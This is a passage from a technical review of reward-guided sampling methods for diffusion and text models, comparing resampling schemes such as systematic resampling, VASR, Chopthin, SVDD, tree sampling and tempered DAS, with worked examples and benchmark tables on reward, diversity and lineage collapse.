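| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| SDXL | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

GenEval wasn't the reward, so these are real improvements in following the prompt, but best-of-4 already achieves 77% to 97% of them. With steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 also beats a single image from SDXL, a model three times its size. The paper reports that steering takes less time, 9.1 seconds compared with 11.5, but it ran on two processors, and on one it took 17.4 seconds.

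Four particles can't represent a tilt as strong as λ = 10. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average ImageReward score was 0.23, and the best of four independent images averaged 0.80. If the scores for one prompt are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.55, so λσ is 5.5 and the target is 15 nats from the base model. The score's upper limit of 2 makes the true distance smaller, but it is very unlikely to be as small as the 1.4 nats that four particles can represent. The best of four finished images would score about 0.4 higher than the second best on average. At λ = 10, that difference gives it more than 50 times the weight, so drawing by weight is nearly the same as picking the best.

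An appendix shows the cost in variety. Singhal and colleagues measured diversity as the average squared distance between the CLIP vectors of the four particles, and GenEval as the average over all particles:

| Generator | Diversity at λ = 0 / 2 / 10 | GenEval at λ = 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.32 / 0.22 / 0.11 | 44.1 / 49.1 / 52.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.10 | 44.8 / 51.1 / 52.2 |
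| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.11 | 51.0 / 55.9 / 57.8 |
| SDXL | 0.29 / 0.21 / 0.11 | 55.7 / 58.6 / 60.3 |

The column for λ = 0 shows independent, unsteered images. At λ = 10, the particles keep only 33% to 37% of the base model's diversity. At λ = 2, they keep more than 70% of it, along with 59% to 85% of the GenEval gain. The weaker tilt looks much better for someone who wants several images to choose from. Like the paper's sample pictures, these figures don't separate the effect of the tilt from the effect of the copying.

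Copying can lower the score of the best image, because near-copies leave fewer separate chances of an exceptional one. In related tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering at λ = 1 raised the average ImageReward score from 0.23 to 0.50, but the best score among the four images dropped from 0.80 to 0.76. Six of the nine reported steered settings had a lower best score than four independent images from the same generator. The other three all used λ = 10 and spread the resampling over most of the process.

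The timing of resampling also affects diversity. In these tests at λ = 10, moving every resampling except the last into the first 30 of the 100 steps raised the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images from 0.09 to 0.19. This happened because the copies had more steps to drift apart. The change also lowered the best score from 0.93 to 0.78, probably because early scores are less reliable.

To avoid needless copying, samplers usually resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles. The appendix reverses this rule, skipping resampling when the ESS is *below* k/2. That would allow copying only when the weights are already fairly even, so it is probably a mistake in the text. At a strong tilt, the correct rule still can't keep the weights even, and only delays when one particle replaces the others.

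### Keeping only the best candidate

Greedy reweighting gives all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate at every step. The best-known example for diffusion models is SVDD (soft value-based decoding), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*. SVDD starts from the current unfinished image, draws several candidates for the next, slightly less noisy one, estimates the value of each, and picks one to continue from. Singhal and colleagues describe this as running best-of-n at each step and then making k copies of the winner.

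In its general form, SVDD picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·value). With exact soft values and unlimited candidates, this would sample from the tilted distribution. But Li and colleagues often recommend setting the temperature to zero, which means always taking the top candidate, and they did so in their experiments. They also replaced the soft value with an estimate of the expected reward or with the score of the predicted clean image.

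A two-step example shows the effect of both changes. After the first step, an image is either a plain sketch or a bold one, with equal probability. The plain sketch always ends with a reward of 1.2. The bold sketch ends with 0 or 2.0, with equal probability, so its expected reward is only 1.0. With four candidates per step, a greedy sampler discards the bold sketch unless all four candidates are bold. Best-of-4 on finished images takes the same number of steps and is included for comparison:

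| Sampler | Plain, ends at 1.2 | Bold, ends at 0 | Bold, ends at 2.0 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.10 |
| Tilted distribution, λ = 2 | 28% | 1% | 70% | 1.75 |
| Greedy, by expected reward | 94% | 0.4% | 6% | 1.24 |
| Greedy, by soft value at λ = 2 | 6% | 6% | 88% | 1.83 |
| Best of 4 finished images | 31% | 0.4% | 68% | 1.74 |

The greedy sampler that uses expected rewards almost always discards the only sketch that could have reached a reward of 2.0. Its mean reward is highest with two candidates per step and falls towards 1.2 as more are added, because the sampler picks the plain sketch more and more reliably. Raising the tilt strength of the exact distribution would instead move nearly all the probability to images with a reward of 2.0. So greedy selection with a poor estimate of value does not sample from the strong-tilt limit of the tilted distribution,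 although that limit is its intended target.

With exact soft values, the greedy sampler finds the bold sketch but keeps the plain sketch only 6% of the time, while the tilted distribution at λ = 2 gives it 28%. Drawing candidates in proportion to their weights would make the plain sketch's share approach 28% as the number of candidates grows.

SVDD does raise the reward in practice. Li and colleagues used 20 candidates per step with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results with best-of-n at roughly equal computing time. When the reward was negative file size, so that smaller files scored higher, the median rose from −101 for the base model to −71 with best-of-n and −51 with SVDD. For an aesthetic score, SVDD barely improved on best-of-n: the medians were 5.62 for the base model, 6.11 with best-of-n and 6.14 with SVDD. A second version of SVDD, with a trained value estimate, reached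 only 5.70. An unreliable look-ahead, as in the example, may partly explain the small gains in aesthetic score.

Singhal and colleagues write that SVDD reduces diversity because all k copies descend from one winner, but Li and colleagues report the opposite. They generated cat pictures with SVDD and with standard sequential Monte Carlo on a batch of 60, using the aesthetic score as the reward. Most of the sequential Monte Carlo images looked alike, while the SVDD images were much more varied and still scored highly. Li and colleagues conclude that a good ESS does not guarantee real variety.

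The two accounts describe different sets of images. SVDD selects only among the candidates for one picture, so the varied cats come from separate runs that never competed. The 60 similar cats come from a single run, in which resampling replaced some unfinished images with copies of others. SVDD also used about 20 times as much computation per picture.

Greedy selection can also move samples far from the base model even when runs are separate. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at a single step adds up to 2.05 nats of KL divergence, the same as choosing once from 20 finished images. Over 50 steps, the total can reach about 100 nats. The divergence for finished images may be much lower, because different paths can lead to similar images, but the sampler still has far more room to exploit errors in the reward than best-of-n.

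The variety of the cats shows that SVDD does not reach its exact target. At a temperature of zero, that target contains only the highest-scoring images the base model can produce. If SVDD reached it, every run would end on one of those few images. The cats vary because each run starts from different noise and can choose only among the 20 candidates it draws at each step.

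## Counting surviving lineages in reward-guided samplers

Resampling evens out the weights, but the copies it makes share the same history up to the split. A particle's lineage is the starting noise it descends from, and the number of surviving lineages can fall but can't rise. Lineage collapse occurs when all surviving particles descend from one or a few early ones.

The effective sample size (ESS) can't detect the loss of lineages, because it depends only on the weights. As Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, standard resampling resets the ESS to its maximum in the same step that deletes lineages. So we have to count the lineages separately.

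### Lineages lost by chance

Most reward-guided samplers use multinomial resampling, which fills each of the K places in the new population with an independent random draw from the old one. Even when all the weights are equal, all K draws miss a given particle with probability (1 − 1/K)^K. With 16 particles this probability is 36%, so an average of 10.3 lineages survive one step. As K grows, this probability approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

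Each further resampling can eliminate more lineages. Singhal and colleagues steered image generation with four particles, resampling up to five times. If every score had been identical and the sampler had resampled all five times, 58% of runs would have ended with a single lineage.

Systematic resampling avoids this waste. It places the particles end to end on a line of length K, giving each a segment as long as its expected number of copies, m. The sampler then draws one random number U between 0 and 1, marks the points U, U + 1, …, U + K − 1, and gives each particle one copy for every point in its segment. With equal weights, every segment has length 1 and contains exactly one point, so no lineage disappears.

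With unequal weights some particles must go. This invented example has K = 8:

| Particle | Expected copies, m | Copies if U = 0.35 | Copies if U = 0.60 | Chance of survival, systematic | Chance of survival, multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
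| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 26% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 18% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

In systematic resampling with U = 0.35, the points 0.35, 1.35, 2.35 and 3.35 all fall in particle 1's segment, which runs from 0 to 3.4. On average, 4.8 of the eight particles survive systematic resampling and 4.0 survive multinomial resampling. Particle 3 has an above-average weight, but multinomial resampling deletes it almost a third of the time.

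Under multinomial resampling, the number of copies has variance m(1 − m/K), which is 1.96 for particle 1. Under systematic resampling, a particle with m = 3.4 gets three copies with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In general, the variance under systematic resampling is f(1 − f), where f is the fractional part of m, and this never exceeds 1/4.

Because the particles share a random number, their counts are no longer independent, and an unlucky order can make them rise and fall together. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) gives a counter-example in which systematic resampling is less accurate than multinomial resampling, however many particles there are. For a similar case, suppose heavy particles with m = 1.5 alternate with light ones with m = 0.5. If U is at most 0.5, every heavy particle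 gets two copies and every light one gets none. If U is above 0.5, every particle gets one. So half the time, all the light particles vanish at once, along with any mode that contains only light particles.

Shuffling the particles before the draw largely removes the problem. Another option is stratified resampling, which draws a separate random point in each unit of the line. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites a proof that stratified resampling gives estimates with lower variance than multinomial resampling, and a counter-example to the convergence of systematic resampling. Systematic resampling is therefore usually better than multinomial resampling, but this is not guaranteed.

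### VASR: two sources of variance

Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *VASR*, apply systematic resampling to reward-guided diffusion models. VASR stands for variance-aware systematic resampling. They consider the total weighted score of the finished images and split its variance, given the current particles, into two parts. The residual part comes from the random numbers of copies, and systematic resampling reduces it. The continuation part comes from the noise that each copy receives after the split. Its expected size is

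Σ wᵢ²·σᵢ² / mᵢ,

where wᵢ is a particle's weight, mᵢ its expected number of copies and σᵢ the standard deviation of the final score, exp(reward), when generation continues from that particle. More copies average out more of the noise, so uncertain particles should get more of them. For two particles of weight 1 with σ = 3 and σ = 1, an equal split of eight copies gives 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. A split of six and two gives 9/6 + 1/2 = 2, the lowest possible value. In general the best choice is mᵢ proportional to wᵢ·σᵢ.

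The value of σᵢ is unknown during generation, so Shekhar and colleagues assume it is proportional to exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the score of the predicted clean image. This makes mᵢ proportional to wᵢ·exp(rᵢ). Each copy then has weight wᵢ/mᵢ, so the extra copies don't count twice.

Together, these two rules reproduce the difference potential of Feynman–Kac steering at λ = 1, apart from an optional rescaling of the scores. After one resampling, a copy's weight is proportional to exp(−rᵢ), so at the next resampling its expected number of copies is proportional to exp(new score − old score). The main change from that version of steering is therefore the systematic draw. The allocation still matters. In a test with 1,000 particles, ignoring the carried weights made an estimate of the continuation variance about eight times as large and nearly doubled the distance between the samples and their target.

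Before each draw, VASR also sorts the particles by wᵢ·exp(rᵢ)/mᵢ. But its allocation makes this ratio identical for all particles, so the order is arbitrary. Shekhar and colleagues report that sorting lowered the variance of the copy counts and improved FID from 0.27 to 0.24. Since the variance of each count, f(1 − f), doesn't depend on the order, the improvement probably has another cause.

### High reward with low diversity

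Shekhar and colleagues' main comparison repeats tests that Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) designed in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*. The base models produce handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the desired class. In another MNIST task, the desired class is either the even digits or the odd digits. Diversity is measured as the mean CLIP distance between pairs of samples, and FID compares the samples with real images of the class (a lower FID is better). Each method used a million evaluations of the diffusion model.

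DPS follows the reward's gradient without resampling. FKD is Feynman–Kac steering, TDS adds gradients to a particle method, and DAS adds gradients and tempering. DTS, which Jain and colleagues propose, searches a tree.

| Method | MNIST: reward / FID / diversity | MNIST even/odd: reward / FID / diversity | CIFAR-10: reward / FID / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | −0.167 / 1.008 / 0.487 | −0.186 / 1.471 / 0.491 | −0.273 / 0.256 / 0.531 |
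| FKD | −0.026 / 0.037 / 0.457 | −0.032 / 0.056 / 0.456 | −0.181 / 0.241 / 0.517 |
| TDS | −0.013 / 0.101 / 0.429 | −0.018 / 0.143 / 0.430 | −0.043 / 0.418 / 0.486 |
| DAS | −0.023 / 0.030 / 0.456 | −0.027 / 0.037 / 0.457 | −0.537 / 0.205 / 0.532 |
| DTS | −0.020 / 0.019 / 0.494 | −0.015 / 0.014 / 0.616 | −0.301 / 0.180 / 0.540 |
| VASR | −0.020 / 0.015 / 0.495 | −0.016 / 0.014 / 0.616 | −0.205 / 0.132 / 0.541 |

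On CIFAR-10, TDS has the highest reward, the lowest diversity and the worst FID, and its sample pictures of cars are nearly identical. At λ = 1, the target is the base distribution multiplied by the classifier's probability for the class. This target has a fixed mean reward, which a sampler can overshoot or undershoot. TDS's reward of −0.043 corresponds to a typical classifier probability of 96%, while DTS, which would be exact with unlimited computation, ended at 74%. TDS has very probably overshot the target's mean reward. Since a tilt of λ = 1 is modest here and DTS keeps its samples varied, the loss of diversity under TDS comes from the sampler.

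VASR matches DTS in diversity on all three tasks. Its clearest advantage is its FID on CIFAR-10, and it ran about 66 times as fast as DTS for the same number of model evaluations. The diversity scores in the even/odd column may be unreliable. A set with five different digits should be more varied than a set with one, yet FKD, TDS and DAS have almost the same diversity in both MNIST tasks. In the original experiments by Jain and colleagues, these methods scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on even and odd digits, about the same as DTS. The large gap in the newer table may come from a different way of computing the score.

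Shekhar and colleagues also counted lineages directly, using 2,000 particles on CIFAR-10. They counted the particles that had at least one copy in the next population. Systematic resampling kept about 1.5 times as many of these particles as multinomial resampling, with the same expected numbers of copies. However, this count covers only a single step. If about 1,500 of 2,000 particles are copied at each of several resamplings, the number of original ancestors at the end can be far below 1,500.

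They then raised λ from 1 to 15 under systematic resampling. The one-step count fell from about 1,500 to about 1,000, and FID worsened from about 0.40 to 1.65. They conclude that lost lineages cause most of the difference in quality between the two schemes. The comparison at fixed λ is better evidence for this, because raising λ also changes the target. At λ = 15 the target favours images that the classifier labels with high confidence, so FID against ordinary photographs would probably get worse even with a perfect sampler.

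### When one particle holds all the weight

Systematic resampling removes only the losses that come from chance. If one particle holds all the weight, then m = K, and both systematic and multinomial resampling fill every place with its copies. The multinomial variance m(1 − m/K) is then zero, so there is no randomness to reduce. Systematic resampling can therefore do little for four particles at λ = 10, where one image often has nearly all the weight.

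VASR-MAX, a variant for text-to-image models, deliberately concentrates the copies. Its formula gives all K places to the highest-scoring particle, much as greedy reweighting does. The published pseudocode concentrates them less, because it first makes a systematic draw, then keeps one copy of every surviving particle and gives only the extra copies to the top scorer. In the example with eight particles and U = 0.60, the formula would leave one parent and the pseudocode would leave five. Shekhar and colleagues don't state which version produced their results, so it's hard to tell how much diversity VASR-MAX loses.

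The researchers acknowledge that VASR-MAX no longer samples from the tilted distribution, and they recommend it when the user wants one good image. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping the best image for each prompt. With ImageReward as the score, it beat FKD at every computing budget and, according to the abstract, came within about 3% of a greedy version of DTS at high budgets, while running about four times as fast. With an aesthetic score, FKD got the highest reward, but its images had visible artefacts and strayed from the prompt. VASR-MAX scored slightly lower, but its images looked better. The researchers judged over-optimisation from sample images, without a separate measure of true reward, and did not report diversity for this test.

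They justify picking the top scorer by arguing that intermediate scores are noisy. For one prompt, they took 40 unfinished images and completed each ten times. The final rewards from a single unfinished image had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.20, while the average rewards of different images ranged from −1.0 to −0.2. The noise can therefore easily reverse the order of two similar candidates, but it rarely hides the difference between a good one and a bad one. Picking the maximum also tends to favour candidates whose scores are too high by chance (the winner's curse), though this may be acceptable when only one image is needed.

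### Rejecting candidates instead of copying them

A text experiment by Madhow and colleagues shows the same trade-off between reward and variety. They asked LLaDA, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. They steered it with sequential Monte Carlo at β = 0.1, using a trained estimate of the soft value. For each number of particles, they varied the ESS threshold, where a higher threshold means more frequent resampling. Higher rewards required higher thresholds, and the outputs had fewer unique four-word sequences as the reward rose.

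Their alternative generates each text separately, so no two outputs share an ancestor. It uses rejection sampling at every step, accepting a proposed next state x with probability exp(v(x) − B), where v is the estimated soft value and B is a ceiling. If no state's value can exceed B, this samples exactly from the distribution that the estimated values define, but it rejects many proposals. For example, if B is 10 and all proposals at the current step have values near 7, the sampler accepts about 5% of them.

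Learnable Chernoff Baselines replace the fixed ceiling with a learned one that depends on the current state. In the same situation, a sampler with a learned ceiling of 7.5 would accept about 61% of candidates. Occasionally a candidate's value exceeds its ceiling. The sampler then accepts it with certainty, but this introduces an error because the candidate should count for more. A setting δ limits how often such errors occur. Lowering δ makes the samples more accurate but requires more candidates.

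| Method | Stories with all three letters correct | Calls to the model per story |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.0% | 32 |
| Best-of-2 | 74.6% | 64 |
| Exact rejection, β = 0.1 | 83.2% | 403 |
| Learned ceiling, β = 0.1 | 81.8% | 51 |

The learned ceiling also matched exact rejection's reward distribution more closely than sequential Monte Carlo did at any number of particles or threshold. The compute comparison is less fair, because Madhow and colleagues count all the compute used by a group of particles towards a single output. They argue that the particles are too similar for more than one to be useful, but that won't be true at every setting.

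The method needs training in advance. For the stories, this took 5,000 generated texts for the value estimate and another 2,500 for the ceilings. Training the ceilings for one value of β took about 15 minutes on one large graphics processor. The advantage was smaller with a learned reward model and 102 prompts not seen in training. The average reward rose by 0.50 standard deviations with 1.75 times the base compute, compared with 0.55 for best-of-2 with twice the base compute. Independent outputs avoid lineage collapse, but errors in the value estimate still affect them.

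### Keeping discarded branches in a tree

Instead of deleting unpromising candidates, Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS) stores every unfinished image it has visited as a node in a tree, and can return to any of them later. It repeats four steps:

1. Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing among the children of each node with probability proportional to exp(λ·estimated value).
2. On reaching a node that has too few children for its number of visits, use the base model to add a new one.
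3. Let the base model complete the image from there, and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Score the finished image and update the values on the way back to the root. Each node's new value is (1/λ)·log of the average of exp(λ·value) over its children.

In the earlier example, the plain sketch always ends with a reward of 1.2, and the bold one ends with 0 or 2.0. With λ = 2, if the first completion of the bold sketch ends with 0, a particle sampler might delete the sketch. DTS still chooses it 8% of the time, so it eventually finds the better ending. Once the tree contains both endings in equal numbers, the bold sketch has a value of 1.66 and DTS chooses it 72% of the time, which is its correct share under the tilted distribution.

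Jain and colleagues prove that DTS samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of iterations grows. In their own tests, DTS matched the FID of the best competing method with up to ten times less computation. On even digits, TDS produced too many twos and too few fours, whereas DTS came closer to the right mixture.

Jain and colleagues also tested DTS*, a greedy version that looks for one high-scoring output. With an aesthetic reward, Feynman–Kac steering scored higher but visibly over-optimised, while the images from DTS* stayed faithful to the prompt. They suggest this is because a soft value depends on how probable an outcome is, so a narrow spike in the reward adds little. This protection weakens as λ rises. In a text experiment that rewarded grammatical sentences, DTS* got the highest reward and kept its wording varied. However, its best setting used the limit of infinite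 λ, where a node's value is the best reward found below it, so the explanation for the images can't account for the text result.

Building the tree takes time because each iteration depends on values from earlier ones, which makes the work harder to run in parallel. Drawing samples from a finished tree takes almost no computation, but when the number of samples far exceeds the number of finished images in the tree, the high-probability images come up repeatedly. These repeats are exact copies, so a tree that is too small itself reduces diversity.

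### Chopthin: carrying unequal weights forward

All the resampling schemes above give the survivors equal weights when the expected number of copies matches the weight. To represent a particle with a small weight, they must either delete it or promote it to full weight. Chopthin, an older method from statistics, allows unequal weights as long as the largest is at most η times the smallest. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, brought it to language models with η = 5.83. It computes a threshold a and treats each particle according to its weight w:

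- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and its weight becomes a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle passes through unchanged.
- If w is higher, Chopthin splits the particle into copies that share its weight.

In the example with eight particles, the threshold is 0.47 when we measure weights by m. Particles 1 to 5 are certain to survive, and particles 6, 7 and 8 survive with probabilities of 64%, 43% and 21%. On average, 6.3 particles survive under Chopthin, compared with 4.8 under systematic resampling and 4.0 under multinomial resampling. Each particle's expected total weight stays the same, so Chopthin doesn't change the target.

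Ahmadi and colleagues used it for power sampling, which draws texts in proportion to p(x)². This is equivalent to a tilt with λ = 1 and the base model's log-probability as the reward. With 32 particles on a set of mathematics problems, the final population contained 15.2 different solutions on average, compared with 13.0 under systematic resampling. Across three language models and five benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the population rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, stayed level in one and fell in one. For one model, the share rose from 84.6% to 87.0% in mathematics and from 50.5% to 54.5% on hard science questions.

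These gains nearly disappear when the sampler picks its final answer in proportion to weight. The mathematics model's accuracy went from 77.0% to 78.0% on one benchmark and from 89.5% to 88.8% on another. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the resampler and the selection method, but it also follows from leaving the target unchanged, because the extra low-weight solutions that Chopthin keeps still have low weights and are unlikely to be picked.

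They therefore merge identical solutions and take a majority vote over the answers of the distinct ones. This improves accuracy but gives up sampling from the target. When both methods used voting, Chopthin beat systematic resampling in nine combinations, tied in two and lost in four. Its largest improvement over the original method, from 29.8% to 40.4%, needed both Chopthin and voting, since voting alone reached 34.3%. Sampling from the same model without steering reached 39.9%. Chopthin adds negligible computing time, since one resampling takes about a quarter of a millisecond, while generating one token for all the particles takes 10 to 15 milliseconds.

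Chopthin still deletes particles whose weights are very far below the largest. This happens often in text diffusion models because the weights multiply over many tokens. *Keep the Lineages Alive* adds a floor that raises every weight to at least 1/K of the largest before resampling. With 16 particles on school mathematics, the average number of surviving original lineages rose from 5.2 under multinomial resampling to 10.0 with the floor. For another model, multinomial resampling left an average of only 1.1. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points across all twelve settings that Ahmadi and colleagues tested.

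Unlike Chopthin itself, the floor changes the distribution that the particles represent. With 16 particles, it can move up to 48% of the total weight in one resampling step, although in the measured runs the raised particles held roughly a tenth of that. Some of the added variety therefore comes from sampling a flatter distribution than the one the reward defines.

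## Stable Diffusion with tempered sampling compared with fine-tuning

Better resampling limits the damage once the weights are uneven. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, introduced a particle method designed to keep the weights from becoming so uneven. Their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), raises the tilt strength gradually during generation (tempering). It also uses the reward's gradient to move each particle towards higher scores before weighting it. They compared DAS with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, and concluded that DAS reaches similar rewards without over-optimising or losing diversity.

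### Raising the tilt gradually

A particle sampler needs a target distribution for every stage of generation. Without tempering, the target for an unfinished image x_t is proportional to p_t(x_t)·exp(λ·r̂(x_t)), where p_t is the base model's distribution at that stage and r̂ is the reward of the predicted clean image. This applies the full tilt from the start, when the predictions are least reliable. DAS multiplies the tilt by a factor s:

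p_t(x_t) · exp( s·λ·r̂(x_t) ).

During sampling, s rises from 0, where the target is pure noise, to 1, where the target is the reward-tilted distribution. After k steps, s equals (1 + γ)^k − 1, up to a maximum of 1. With the usual settings of γ = 0.008 and 100 steps, s is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50 and 1 after 87. An adaptive version raises s at each step as far as it can without the effective sample size (ESS) falling below a chosen value.

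Suppose two particles start with predicted aesthetic scores of 5.6 and 5.5. For this reward, Kim and colleagues set β = 0.01, so λ = 100. Without tempering, the first particle immediately gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the second. With tempering, they start with equal weights, and after one step the ratio is 1.08. If the gap of 0.1 lasted to the end, the ratio would still reach about 22,000. Tempering therefore leaves the final tilt unchanged but postpones most of the selection until the predictions are better, which gives a low-scoring particle time to improve.

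### Moving particles before weighting them

At each step, the base model draws the next, slightly less noisy image from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. DAS shifts the mean in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest:

new mean = μ + σ²·s·λ·∇r̂(x_t).

The weights must correct for this shift. If p is the probability density of the base model's step and m is that of the shifted step, the weight is

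w = ( p/m ) · exp( s_new·λ·r̂(x_new) − s_old·λ·r̂(x_old) ).

A particle that moves far in the direction of the gradient gains predicted reward, but its ratio p/m falls. If the predicted reward were a linear function of the image, the two effects would cancel exactly, and every image that could follow from a given particle would have the same weight. Without the shift, randomness in the draw would make the weights uneven. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal step, which the shifted one approximates, minimises the variance of the weight given the particle's current state.

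Real rewards aren't linear, so the approximation gets worse as the shift grows. Tempering also helps here because it keeps the shift small in the early steps. Particles that come from different places still have different weights, so DAS resamples whenever the ESS falls below a threshold. Along a whole path, the exponential terms multiply to exp(λ·r(x)) and the ratios p/m undo the effect of the gradient, so neither tempering nor the gradient changes the final target.

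### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that averages over the weighted particles converge to averages under the tilted distribution as the number of particles goes to infinity. It assumes that the reward, its gradient and the range of possible images are bounded. Normal noise is unbounded, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but cutting off its extreme tails would make no practical difference.

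Another theorem gives an upper bound on the variance of these averages when the number of particles is large. The bound with tempering is no larger than the bound without it, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller variance. The two bounds can also be equal, because they depend on the worst steps of the run and the last step applies the full tilt either way.

The bounds are also far too large to be informative. If β is 0.01 and the rewards span 2 points, one constant in the bound is at least e^200, and the bound grows exponentially with the square of that constant. Evidence for tempering with 4 or 16 particles therefore has to come from experiments.

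### Clusters that training missed

To test on a problem with a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to produce points in a plane, grouped in several clusters. One reward was −x²/100 − y². Moving 5 units from the centre lowers the reward by 0.25 along the x-axis but by 25 along the y-axis, so the tilted distribution can contain clusters that lie far apart along x.

Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation, which trains the generator by passing the reward's gradient back through it, both missed some of the target's clusters. Steering by the gradient without weights gave low rewards. DAS found all the clusters and had the smallest earth mover's distance from the target, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The target here was diverse, so the trained models missed clusters because training failed to reach the target.

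Kim and colleagues blame the "mode-seeking" KL divergence, an explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Results in Kim and colleagues' appendix suggest that the divergence is at most part of the cause. They trained four models on the same divergence, starting from either pre-trained or random parameters, with or without the target's gradient built into the network. Only the randomly initialised model with the built-in gradient found every cluster. Kim and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model is more prone to collapse because at first it can generate only samples like those of the base model. DAS still came closer to the target than the best of the four.

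### Stable Diffusion and unseen rewards

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 particles. The rewards were an aesthetic score, tested with animal names as prompts, and PickScore, a model of human preferences, tested with more varied prompts. The fine-tuning methods compared with DAS included DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and AlignProp, which uses direct backpropagation. To detect over-optimisation, Kim and colleagues also scored the images with HPSv2 and ImageReward, two preference models whose scores DAS had not optimised. They measured diversity with truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) and mean pairwise LPIPS.

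DDPO and AlignProp generally reached high target scores, but with low diversity and poor scores on the unseen rewards. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp didn't prevent this. The gradient-only methods kept their diversity but raised the target score much less. DAS matched or beat the fine-tuned models on the target reward and did about as well as the gradient-only methods on the other measures. AlignProp's training mostly ended in unrecognisable images, so the comparison uses versions of its models from before that happened.

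These are the results with PickScore as the target, including a test on the larger generator SDXL with only four particles:

| Generator | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | TCE | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
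| SDXL with DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |
| SDXL fine-tuned with DiffusionDPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 46.7 | 0.61 |

DiffusionDPO trains on pairs of images that people have compared. Its model was as diverse as DAS by LPIPS and slightly more diverse by TCE, although its PickScore was hardly higher than the base model's. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always reduce diversity. Two fine-tuning methods newer than DDPO and AlignProp also aim to reduce over-optimisation. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) alternates between searching for diverse, high-reward images and training the model on them, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* uses a new form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

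The gains on HPSv2 and ImageReward are good evidence that DAS wasn't just exploiting a quirk of PickScore, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the images. All three models learned from human choices between images, and PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, so they may share some errors. Kim and colleagues show sample pictures but report no human ratings.

The paper also doesn't state, in the main text or the appendix, whether diversity was measured within one run or across separate runs. Diversity could be high across separate runs even if lineages collapsed within each run, so the published figures don't show whether the particles in one group vary much.

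### How much tempering contributes

Kim and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score with 1 to 32 particles and checked the results with ImageReward. Without tempering, ImageReward scores were low even with 32 particles, whereas 4 or 8 particles with tempering were enough for high scores on both measures. Tempering worked with schedules that reached the full tilt after about 30 or 90 steps, and with the adaptive schedule. It also kept the images closer to those the base model can produce.

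The sampler causes this kind of over-optimisation. An exact sampler would rarely produce images that are very improbable under the base model, but a strong gradient can push a particle towards them, and a few particles can't correct the error. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that methods that search over pixels, or over the compressed image representation that many generators use, can achieve a high reward with meaningless noise patterns. Its method instead adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt, which these generators use as a reference point.

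The ablation doesn't separate the effect of tempering from that of weaker guidance, so some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance, whatever its timing. In DAS, the tempering factor s multiplies the gradient as well as the weights, and it averages 0.52 over 100 steps of the usual schedule. For gradients of the same size, tempering therefore roughly halves the total guidance. A higher β without tempering would also weaken the guidance, but Kim and colleagues report only changes to the schedule and the number of particles.

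In another test, DAS scored higher than both best-of-n and a plain particle sampler on PickScore and the unseen HPSv2, at equal compute and with up to 128 particles. The plain sampler used neither tempering nor gradients, so this test can't separate their effects either.

### An exact sampler still needs the right reward

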